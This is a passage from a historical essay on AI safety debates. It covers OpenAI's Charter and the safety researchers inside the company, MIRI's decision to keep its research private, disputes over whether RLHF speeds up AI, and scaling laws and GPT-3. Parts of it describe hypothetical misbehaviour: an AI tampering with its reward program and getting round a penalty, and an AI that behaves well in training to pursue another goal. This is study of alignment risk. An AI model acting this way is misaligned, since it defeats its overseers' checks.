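Talent and attention are harder to check. Constantin made the more detailed case. She distinguished the problem Christiano worked on, controlling systems like those machine learning was already producing, from the problem of controlling a machine that could rewrite and improve itself. She thought the first was much easier and did not object to people starting with it, but she worried that technical people would mistake it for the whole problem because OpenAI was the largest and most visible institution in AI safety. They also had a motive to believe this. If AI safety is much like ordinary machine learning, researchers can move between the two without hurting their careers. She called that idea "a *dangerously seductive meme*" and expected the real work to need new fields of mathematics or computer science.

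Christiano replied that MIRI's researchers thought his problem had no solution, at least for arbitrarily powerful systems, not that it was too easy. He put the chance that his approach could work at about one half. He argued that, given those odds, people should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying a community behind an extremely hard one.

This exchange shows a gap in Hoffman's argument. He treated safety research on machine learning as a distraction if current methods would not lead to superintelligence, and he thought it more than 50% likely that MIRI was right about the need for a different kind of safety work. But current methods might lead to superintelligence, and if so, the same research was directly relevant and the laboratories were a natural place to do it. Hoffman answered that in that case "AI safety" would just be part of capabilities research and would not need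 its own name. Christiano asked why that followed. A problem can be part of building good AI and still get too little attention from people who mainly want results soon.

He did concede one point without argument, which was that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time.

### Influence from within

The defenders' main argument was that somebody who cared about safety had to be inside the companies. In a 2018 interview, Christiano divided the work of safety researchers into two jobs. One was to find out how to build an aligned system, which required colleagues who were good at machine learning but not necessarily the best in the world. The other was to affect how a company built its most powerful system, and he saw no practical way to do this without having people on the project who had made alignment their career.

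He thought they could work at any of the companies likely to matter and gather where they were needed as the danger approached, so they did not have to guess years in advance which company that would be. He hoped companies would by then be actively looking for them. In the same interview, he said people interested in alignment should create new AI developers only for a very significant reason, because more developers make agreement harder. He also expected the way people behaved, including whether they could reach agreements, to affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance.

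Other defenders stressed credibility with machine learning researchers. Jeffrey Ladish wrote in 2017 that these researchers would listen to people who had made real advances in the field, and that neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute could produce anything as convincing to them. If he was right, safety researchers had to do some capabilities research to get the field's attention, and the benefit depended on how they used that attention.

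OpenAI made a similar argument for itself in its Charter, a statement of principles that it published in April 2018. It wrote that to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. To address the fear of a race, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. This would typically happen if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Packt quotes a passage in which OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

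The promise to stop would have answered Hoffman's objection only at the end of a race. Until then, OpenAI meant to stay at the front, which puts pressure on the others. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success, and most companies in a race think better of themselves than of their competitors. OpenAI later dropped the promise, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, which compares the Charter with the company's 2026 principles.

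OpenAI's critics and insiders agreed about what the organisation mostly did. A few days after the Charter appeared, Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that much of its research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities in specific areas" (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). He listed new algorithms, tools for other researchers, policy work and a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2 before he mentioned AI safety.

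Clark also told the subcommittee that AI systems make mistakes that seem alien to their developers, and that these mistakes might keep AI out of fields that demand ironclad guarantees. He said safety research might deal with some of these problems. DeepMind's researchers would make the same bottleneck argument seven months later, but Clark presented it to Congress simply as a benefit.

### Why the dispute stayed mostly private

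People had discussed for years whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase the existential risks from AI, but much of that discussion took place in conversation. Hoffman wrote in 2017 that he had talked to many people in the field who would construct the best case for OpenAI, but to none who would defend its original plan as their own opinion. One reader thanked him for saying what many had presumably been thinking, and suspected that people were uncomfortable pointing out Musk's mistakes because of his standing. In August 2020 someone on LessWrong was still asking whether OpenAI's work would increase these risks, and linked to Hoffman's essay.

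The people who knew most could not speak freely. One commenter who defended the grant knew things through her friend Dario Amodei that she could not share. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant. When someone later asked what Karnofsky had achieved on OpenAI's board, one person recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee had mentioned positive changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

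Some people also feared making enemies. The first commenter on LessWrong reported that a researcher at a leading machine learning group was less worried about superintelligence than about being murdered by people from the forum's community. Another commenter claimed to have received death threats over an AI project, and others demanded proof. Christiano objected more mildly that it was unhelpful to keep attacking OpenAI for its early messages about openness when critics could support a better interpretation of the word. Anyone who hoped to influence OpenAI or work there had similar reasons to be tactful.

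Outsiders could see the drawbacks of working within a laboratory much more easily than the benefits, because they could see a new model but not a successful objection raised in a meeting.

### What became of the insiders

When Musk left the board in early 2018, Karnofsky became one of only four members. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would spend more on staff and on the computing needed for "consequential breakthroughs". Karnofsky may have supported the plan, accepted it, or argued against it and lost. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

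All three men whose ties Open Philanthropy had disclosed left OpenAI within five years of the grant. Dario Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with Clark, his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He later said that it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and better to pursue one's own. Christiano left in early 2021 to start a research non-profit. Karnofsky, who was by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his board seat the same year.

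In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. Open Philanthropy had once thought the board's legal authority worth $30 million and much of Karnofsky's time, but the directors could not use it against the employees and the main investor.

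Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. A forum commenter noted that this was smaller than it sounded, because the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the supply in 2027.

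Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic. In October, Miles Brundage, who had led a team advising on readiness for AGI, also left, and OpenAI disbanded that team.

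Resignations give a one-sided picture, since people who win their arguments usually stay and say little about it. Still, Leike complained about computing power and priorities, which safety researchers had joined the company to influence. Christiano had hoped that companies would compete for alignment specialists as powerful AI came closer. That hope held up better in one respect, since several of those who left OpenAI found work at another frontier lab.

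By Hoffman's reasoning about races, however, Anthropic was part of the harm, because people who could not steer OpenAI had set up another competitor. Anthropic also justified building frontier models much as OpenAI had in its Charter, by claiming that a company has to be at the front to make AI safe.

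## 2017–2022: The theory camp's argument against experiments

In November 2018, seven months after OpenAI published its Charter, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. Its staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety (MIRI 2018). Nate Soares, the executive director, signed the announcement, though several colleagues wrote parts of it. It is one of the fullest statements from those years of how the theory camp thought safety research could advance capabilities, though it is mainly about theoretical research.

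MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which Soares explained as making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, at ten he was as confused as the best mathematicians of 1700 about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought that researchers still lacked such concepts for "aiming" an AI at a task.

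The institute was also running experiments of its own. In 2017 it had begun building software to test its researchers' intuitions, and it was now hiring engineers. One goal was to find an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but that designers could understand and direct from the start. MIRI did not expect the result to compete with machine learning on speed or convenience. So the theory camp's doubts were about experiments that tried to make existing kinds of systems behave better, not about experiments as such.

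### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Several of Soares's reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could not express it mathematically. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce hundreds of pages to a few equations.

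He also worried that an insight into alignment might also be an insight into building AI. MIRI's researchers knew of this risk, and some had started to shy away from new ideas because it took so much effort to work out where an idea might lead in five or ten years. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them think first and decide later whether to publish. MIRI's evidence for this benefit came from its own researchers' reports, and it gave no figures.

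Soares used two analogies, interval arithmetic and probability theory, for how a successful theory of alignment might affect capabilities. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. The method guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If alignment theory is like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot classify a picture of a cat, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If alignment theory is like probability theory, publishing it might help people build dangerous systems. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had, so he favoured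 caution and possibly very long delays.

The danger also depended on timelines. If deep learning was already close to AGI, new theory would come too late to influence capabilities research, and publishing it would do little harm. Soares thought this plausible, but people at MIRI disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. By contrast, work on current systems is most dangerous if deep learning leads to AGI, because that is when improving deep learning matters most.

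In the announcement, Soares complained that most research motivated by AGI safety was really a form of outreach, and said MIRI could do more good by working directly on the core problems. In a footnote, he named Paul Christiano at OpenAI as one outsider who was already doing "exactly that". He did not claim there that preference learning was speeding up AI.

He expected the policy to have significant drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work was worth funding. It would also lose the benefit of speeding up other people's safety research, though this worried him less. He planned to work on the hiring problem but expected most of the other drawbacks to remain in full.

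Readers raised some of the same drawbacks after Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the announcement on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). Ben Pace commented that the policy was a very bad strategy for building the field, but a sensible one for an organisation that cared only about research progress. A student who planned a dissertation on AI systems with limited influence feared duplicating results MIRI already had. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Jack Clark of OpenAI said it was useful that somebody had taken this step, if only because others would learn the consequences.

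### The argument against experiments

By 2022 Soares was applying the worry to other people's work. *A note about differential technological development*, the forum post with the toy model of 1,000 person-years, was his. He had occasionally heard researchers admit that their work advanced capabilities but defend it on the grounds that it advanced alignment more. He thought that in most such cases the work did more harm than good. The full argument behind this view, put together from his note and from what others wrote between 2013 and 2023, goes as follows:

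1. A fix for a current system makes the system more useful, and this speeds up AI.
2. The fix will not carry over to a superintelligent system, so it adds little safety where it matters.
3. Alignment needs years of thinking that people have to do in sequence, and faster AI leaves fewer years.
4. Such experiments therefore do more harm than good.

The steps have different authors, and nobody seems to have published all of them together in 2017 or 2018.

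### Usefulness and speed

Empirical researchers had been advertising their work as useful since 2016. The disagreement was about how much that work affected the pace of AI. It became explicit after Christiano (2023) defended his early work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, and Oliver Habryka replied by recalling how he had argued about it since about 2021.

Habryka recalled that the main disagreement in those conversations was whether RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. He said it was not about whether others would have done the work anyway, because the people working on RLHF were arguing that nobody else was likely to do it. He remembered Christiano reasoning that if RLHF removed such an obstacle, researchers who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka said he might have the details wrong, and Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody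 to do RLHF eventually.

If Christiano did argue that way, his own recollection that most researchers before 2017 thought the method impractical counts against the argument. Researchers who wrongly think a method is impractical will ignore it no matter how valuable it is, so their lack of interest is weak evidence of its commercial importance.

Christiano's stronger reply was that safety researchers who took the objection seriously would have to avoid every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, and perhaps all engineering. They would then have no practice in turning an idea into a working system when they finally had an idea that mattered. He thought this lack of practice already distorted judgements about what was feasible. He said that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work, although some were not much more complicated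 than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters.

He also compared holding back RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might make sense for someone who wants lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm taxes do. He argued that RLHF did not seem to add the kind of ability that makes AI dangerous, and that it affected the danger only indirectly, by making AI more useful. But the critics' argument about sales also concerned an indirect effect, so the tax analogy does not answer Habryka's charge.

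One commenter on Soares's note wanted to narrow the meaning of "capabilities" instead. The commenter argued that the time until AI surpasses people depends mostly on how fast companies scale up their models, and that research on prompts or on the inner workings of networks hardly changes it. The commenter also asked whether empirical alignment research that adds nothing to capabilities is possible even in principle. If it isn't, the first step of the argument counts against all empirical alignment research, and the argument depends on how much that research advances capabilities.

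### Whether the fixes carry over

By 2018, MIRI had written that even after major advances in making current systems robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice. Soares illustrated the danger with evolution, which selected genes for spreading themselves but produced people who use birth control. An AI trained to do well by one standard might similarly pursue something else, and its developers might not notice until it was powerful.

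In 2022 Soares and Yudkowsky wrote more about why fixes would fail at that point. Yudkowsky argued that developers can train and correct an AI only where its mistakes are survivable, but that its alignment then has to hold where they are not. Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities begin to extend to many new kinds of problems while its alignment does not.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave a more concrete example in 2023. Suppose an AI learns to tamper with the program that hands out its rewards. A researcher adds a penalty that applies whenever a simple search finds an easy way for the AI to get inside that program, and the tampering stops. A more competent AI might learn many harmless-looking things by exploring its surroundings without triggering the penalty, and later combine them into a plan it had never tried. The experiment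 would have shown that the penalty works on an AI that lacks this ability. The commenter also thought that realistic laboratory examples of dangerous behaviour would advance capabilities, because the closest imitation of a dangerous system gets its abilities the same way that system does.

Christiano answered that nobody knew which fixes would carry over, and that building and studying systems was a good way to find out. The theory camp feared, among other things, that an AI might behave well in training only because this served some other goal. Christiano thought the existing arguments made this plausible, but said they could not bring anyone to 90% confidence rather than 50%, and he considered the question completely open until people ran experiments. He also pointed out that most arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and that it was unclear how far beyond. If RLHF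 kept working for a while past human level, the systems it aligned could help with the harder cases.

DeepMind's Jan Leike and a colleague had discussed the same issue at a conference in London in 2018. They considered the analogy of someone studying road safety in the age of horse-drawn carriages. That person would worry about manure in the streets and fail to foresee exhaust fumes, but could also invent brakes, stop lights and seat belts, all of which cars need. Leike added that this person might imagine extremely fast horses and propose roads without pedestrians. The two accepted that some of their concerns would turn out to be irrelevant. But they were fairly confident about the general framework, and would have been very surprised if general AI did not involve an agent learning from some kind of reward.

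The analogy shows that some precautions still work after a technology changes, but not that any particular one will. It also doesn't address Yudkowsky's point that an AI may behave differently once it can do lasting damage, because a car doesn't behave well in tests in order to get onto the road.

In the 2023 discussion of his post on RLHF, Christiano conceded that he had been wrong by a factor of about 100 about how large models had to be before more ambitious schemes, such as debate between AI systems, started giving interesting results. He had expected this to happen with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF did not go well on GPT-3 either and seems to have started working only later. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact, since safety researchers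 could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models. This helps the critics because it suggests that some early experiments gave up time for benefits that were not yet available, but it leaves the general case for experiments intact.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

The claim about sequential research is older than the dispute over RLHF. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) suspected that friendly AI (FAI), roughly what people now call aligned AI, depended on a series of deep insights. Unfriendly AI could be built from many pieces developed side by side, so it "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". Slower economic growth might then be good because it would leave more time for research on friendly AI.

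Wei Dai illustrated the idea with numbers in the comments. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and people start out doing 10 units of the first and 1 of the second each year. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In either case, safety researchers will have finished only 100 of their 2,000 units, because they always do a tenth as much work as everyone else. Slower growth gives them another 65 years in which that ratio might change. Yudkowsky expected such a change to come from the community around effective altruism, which was growing faster than the economy. Someone replied that it also mattered how much that community's growth depended on the economy's.

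Christiano objected at the time that the argument needed many claims to be true together, including that AI was coming fairly soon and that the main obstacle was the lack of a theory of how an AI could keep its goals stable. Yudkowsky said the argument's main weak point was its claims about the need for such a theory and how hard it would be to develop. He still put the odds at between 2:1 and 4:1 that friendly AI involved problems that needed deep insight and were hard to divide among many people. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* objected that growth should make work in a given area less parallel, which would give a relative advantage to projects whose steps must be done in sequence.

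The idea that AI safety research is harder to parallelize than AI research seems to have spread for years more by conversation than in print. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* was a forum question from someone who had seen Yudkowsky make the claim a few times but could not find an article about it. One answer cited the 2013 post, and another mentioned a podcast interview in which Christiano appeared to disagree. MIRI had repeated the idea in 2018, writing that naming the alignment problem precisely was probably "a serial challenge" because some confusions clear up only after others have. But MIRI was explaining why it was not trying to influence the wider field. Soares seems to have been the first to use the idea at length to argue against research that mixes alignment with capabilities.

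Soares's 2022 note imagines a conversation with a conscientious capabilities researcher, who expects alignment to be much easier once there is an artificial mind to study, because the best scientists will then take an interest and companies will pay for the work. Soares answers that this would add many researchers but only a few calendar years. He thought mathematics and physics often advance when one generation builds on slightly wrong concepts and the next, trained on them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argued, adding more people can't fit them into five years. He wrote elsewhere that alignment researchers did not seem to "stack", since each talented newcomer tended to start in a new direction instead of helping to finish an existing one.

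Commenters on *A note about differential technological development* questioned this on several grounds. One noted that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up enormously in wartime, when governments can put many people on a problem. Someone replied that engineers can work in parallel only once they know what they are building, and that alignment had not reached that stage. Another commenter doubted that anyone could identify the crucial sequential problems in advance, because finding them might require the results of parallel research.

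In a further reply, a commenter asked whether building AGI also has a sequential part. If it does, an experiment that adds only to the parallel part of capabilities research may not make AGI arrive sooner. For example, suppose AGI needs ten years of successive discoveries and six years of routine engineering that can be done at the same time. Cutting the engineering to five years would not change the date. The commenter suspected that Soares would see little sequential work left in building AGI. If scaling up existing methods is enough, there probably is little left, which makes the objection weak.

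Christiano also argued that slowing down would gain less time than it seemed to. If people avoid RLHF, he argued, they will underestimate AI for longer and spend less on it, which creates an overhang, a gap between what AI could already do and what people have built or noticed. When they do notice, progress may be faster and more abrupt. He preferred a world in which the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which they cost $1 billion, because in the cheaper world companies can still raise their spending very quickly. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of going slowly, especially as he expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study. One commenter asked whether it would be better to use the delay to agree not to rush forward afterwards.

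Soares therefore wanted more of the early years, when a few people can think without pressure, while Christiano wanted the late years to last longer and go more smoothly. Neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement, because the alignment problem was still unsolved and nobody could say how the work would divide up.

### Theory and the final balance

Soares felt much better about work on the foundations of agency, though he thought some of it might also advance capabilities. He thought this work contributed more of the sequential progress he considered scarce, and would solve a larger part of the problem if it succeeded beyond his expectations. He also expected theorists to be more careful about publishing, and most machine learning researchers to overlook a theoretical result that leaked.

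This is consistent if sequential progress really is the scarce resource. However, experimenters can practise discretion too. Soares acknowledged this when a reader asked why he had put Anthropic on his list of companies whose staff did harm. He replied that a company's commitment not to advance the public frontier reduced the damage, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing best on this.

He also gave theorists a reason to be careful. Unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines, he wrote, but it may shorten them a lot if it does, whereas somebody else would probably have had a mainstream idea within months or years. With invented numbers, a theory that has a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by ten years shortens timelines by 1.2 months on average, and an experiment that has a 50% chance of bringing it forward by two months shortens them by one month. Theory with a small chance of a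 breakthrough can therefore shorten timelines as much on average as experiments do. MIRI had illustrated this kind of risk with probability theory in 2018.

The last step of the argument, from some harm to net harm, requires weighing the safety gained against the time lost. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* tried to avoid this comparison by arguing that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner or in a different way. He added that, by the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also be harmless because people would have done it anyway, and that any bad effect of RLHF still had to be weighed against the good ones.

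A reply to Soares proposed measuring the time between understanding roughly what AGI will consist of and reaching strong superintelligence instead. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period would be worth 0.5–1% of the future, and that building systems close to the limit of what is possible might lengthen it. Another person expected the period to be negative, because companies would build a superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. People with such different expectations would disagree about an experiment's value even if they agreed on how many weeks closer it had brought AGI.

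### What became of the undisclosed research

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on its private programme but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it dropped the programme as its main effort. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as writing that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also gone too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive.

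Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI was no more hopeful about other people's approaches than before, and said its next projects were unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee described a large research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, although it had produced "(essentially) nothing". Given those dates, the employee may have been describing a later effort.

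The outcome is weak evidence about whether secrecy prevented harm, since a programme that failed to produce new foundations for AI probably had nothing that would have sped AI up. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure because outsiders could not point out mistakes, one of the drawbacks Soares had accepted in 2018. Outsiders still cannot judge which of his three explanations is right.

The failure weakens the argument from sequential time in practice. Extra years help theory only if somebody uses them to make progress, and the institute that had argued hardest for theoretical work spent about three years on a programme it then abandoned. Supporters could reply that a field with this little progress needs more time.

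MIRI eventually drew that conclusion. In 2023 it began to prioritize policy and public communication over research, and in 2024 it explained that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought humans should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They hoped people would first make themselves more intelligent, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and then solve the problem.

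## 2018–2023: Training larger language models for the sake of safety

The schemes that Christiano and Geoffrey Irving hoped to build on human feedback needed an AI that could reason in ordinary language, which nobody had in 2018. Some safety researchers at OpenAI therefore wanted larger language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. By mid-2020 OpenAI had measured how steadily these models improve with size, published the results and trained GPT-3.

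### What debate and amplification needed

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a long contract is fair. In amplification, she asks an AI assistant to split the question into smaller ones, such as what clause 12 lets the landlord do and whether that is usual. Other copies of the assistant answer these, and she combines the answers. The assistant cannot help her if it cannot tell useful sub-questions from irrelevant ones, and a mistake in one of the smaller answers can make the final answer wrong.

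In debate, one copy of the model argues that the contract is fair and another argues that it is not. The second copy points to clause 12, the first replies, and the tenant has to read only that clause. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. But this works only if the model can find the weak point in its opponent's argument and explain it so that a person can check it. A weak model would produce nonsense on both sides, which would not help the tenant judge the contract.

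When Irving, Christiano and Amodei published the idea of debate in 2018, they tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels, and two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, each arguing for a different digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The result suggested that strong debaters could help a weak judge, but it gave no evidence about arguments in words. Irving's team turned to language the same year. According to Christiano, the team had to build much of the infrastructure for large language models itself, because OpenAI was developing GPT-2, its 2019 model, at the same time.

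Christiano underestimated by a factor of 100 how large a model both schemes would need. He had expected Curie to be large enough, and outsiders usually assume that Curie had 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. If so, a model a hundred times larger would have 670 billion, nearly four times as many as GPT-3. The schemes needed even larger models than he had thought, which supports the original reason for training them. But it also means that GPT-3 was of little use for debate, although it was already good enough to attract customers.

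### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported how a language model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

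They measured performance by the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.6 means about 20%. Kaplan and colleagues found that three simple formulas fitted the results:

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

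*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

*N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary and word positions. *D* is the number of training tokens. *C* is the computing power used, in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetical operations. Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not holding the model back, and the formula for *C* assumes that the developer divides the budget in the best way. The exponents determine what a tenfold increase achieves:

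| Tenfold increase in | Factor by which the loss changes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^−0.076 = 0.84 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 10^−0.095 = 0.80 | 20% |
| Computing power | 10^−0.050 = 0.89 | 11% |

The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of data, and 1.93 for a model with 15 billion. The typical probability assigned to the right token therefore rises from 10% to about 14.5%. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 16%, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was ending.

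They also worked out how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much data. The advice favored size even though the table shows that extra data reduces the loss more than extra parameters do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a given loss. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that the advice had favored size too heavily over data, but for two years it was the best published guidance.

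The design of the network mattered much less. At a fixed number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. A 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its laws would eventually fail. If data grows as slowly as the paper recommended, the formula for computing power will at some point predict a lower loss than that amount of data can support. The paper estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. It also warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, much as steady economic growth does not reveal which technologies are behind it.

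### GPT-3 as the test

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, a set of eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had more than 100 times as many parameters as any model in the scaling study. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, the largest GPT-3 model took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, which is within a factor of three of the point where they expected the scaling laws to break down.

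The loss stayed close to the laws' prediction as computing power increased roughly another hundredfold. The third formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for this budget.

The more important result concerned performance on specific tasks, which the formulas could not predict. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included a few examples of the task than when it included none. GPT-2 had mostly been unable to learn from such examples. On some tasks GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for them, though not on the language-understanding tests SuperGLUE and SQuAD2.

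*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3. Participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more parameters and data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. One compared work on such models to particle accelerator experiments because it needed many people with different skills.

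### What a competitor could learn

Since 2020, a company considering spending ten times more on a language model has been able to estimate the result with a formula instead of guessing. The figures below come from the third formula and from the recommended growth in model size.

| Computing power (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token | Relative model size |
|---|---|---|---|
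| 10 | 2.37 | 9% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% | 155 |

A competitor could check OpenAI's numbers for itself by training a few small models cheaply, checking that their losses lay on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, and extending the line to its planned budget. Competitors also learned from OpenAI's results that variations in network design would make little difference, so money and computing power mattered more than secret techniques. Bostrom had worried in 2017 that openness would leave only computing power and data to separate the leader from everyone else, and competitors could now use the scaling laws to predict how much their models would improve with more of both.

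An investor could reasonably have asked why anyone would pay for a lower loss, which is worth nothing by itself. The GPT-3 paper linked lower loss to better performance on many tasks. Competitors probably learned much more from the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper together than they would have from either alone.

If Kaplan and colleagues had not published their scaling laws, someone else might soon have done so. They cited earlier work that had found similar power laws, and noted that another paper with similar predictions had appeared just after they finished. Others could therefore have found the laws more easily than they could have built GPT-3, which took a large budget and a willingness to risk it.

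### What people said at the time

Anthropic's founders have often described this work as part of a safety plan. Records from before 2021 show who took part but contain little about their motives.

Amodei was working on safety when the scaling work began to take shape. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduces him as the leader of OpenAI's safety research team. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the blogger jefftk summarised Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also had substantial value for current problems, and that people could pursue it like any other machine learning research. This view is consistent with a decision to scale up for the sake of safety, but the summary is about safety research in general and isn't evidence of such a decision.

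80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists the six people behind the 2017 paper on human preferences. Two of them, Amodei and Tom Brown, also co-wrote the scaling study, which Kaplan and McCandlish led with guidance from Amodei throughout. All four later helped to found Anthropic. We can't tell from their names alone why the study's six other co-authors took part.

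Kaplan and colleagues gave scientific reasons for choosing language. They wrote that people can express and evaluate most reasoning tasks in language, and that the world's text supplies plenty of data. Their introduction does not mention safety. This is weak evidence against a safety motive, because technical papers often leave out why their authors care about the work. However, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the 2017 preference paper had both discussed safety openly.

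### What the founders remembered

After leaving OpenAI, the founders gave several accounts of how scaling and safety were connected. Safety generally plays a larger role in the later accounts.

In a 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, the Amodeis described a team known for GPT-3 and scaling laws that had "also done a lot of different safety research together". This wording implies that the same people worked on scaling and safety as separate activities.

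Anthropic published its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. According to this account, some of the founders had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and in 2019 they made the idea precise with scaling laws, which partly justified the cost of GPT-3. A footnote adds "another underlying motivation", which was to move towards AIs that could read and write, because these would be easier to train and study in relation to human values.

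In September 2023, Amodei told Fortune that his group had held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI. The first was that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end. The second was that scaling was not enough, because adding computing power does not set a model's values. He did not say that he had adopted the first belief because of the second.

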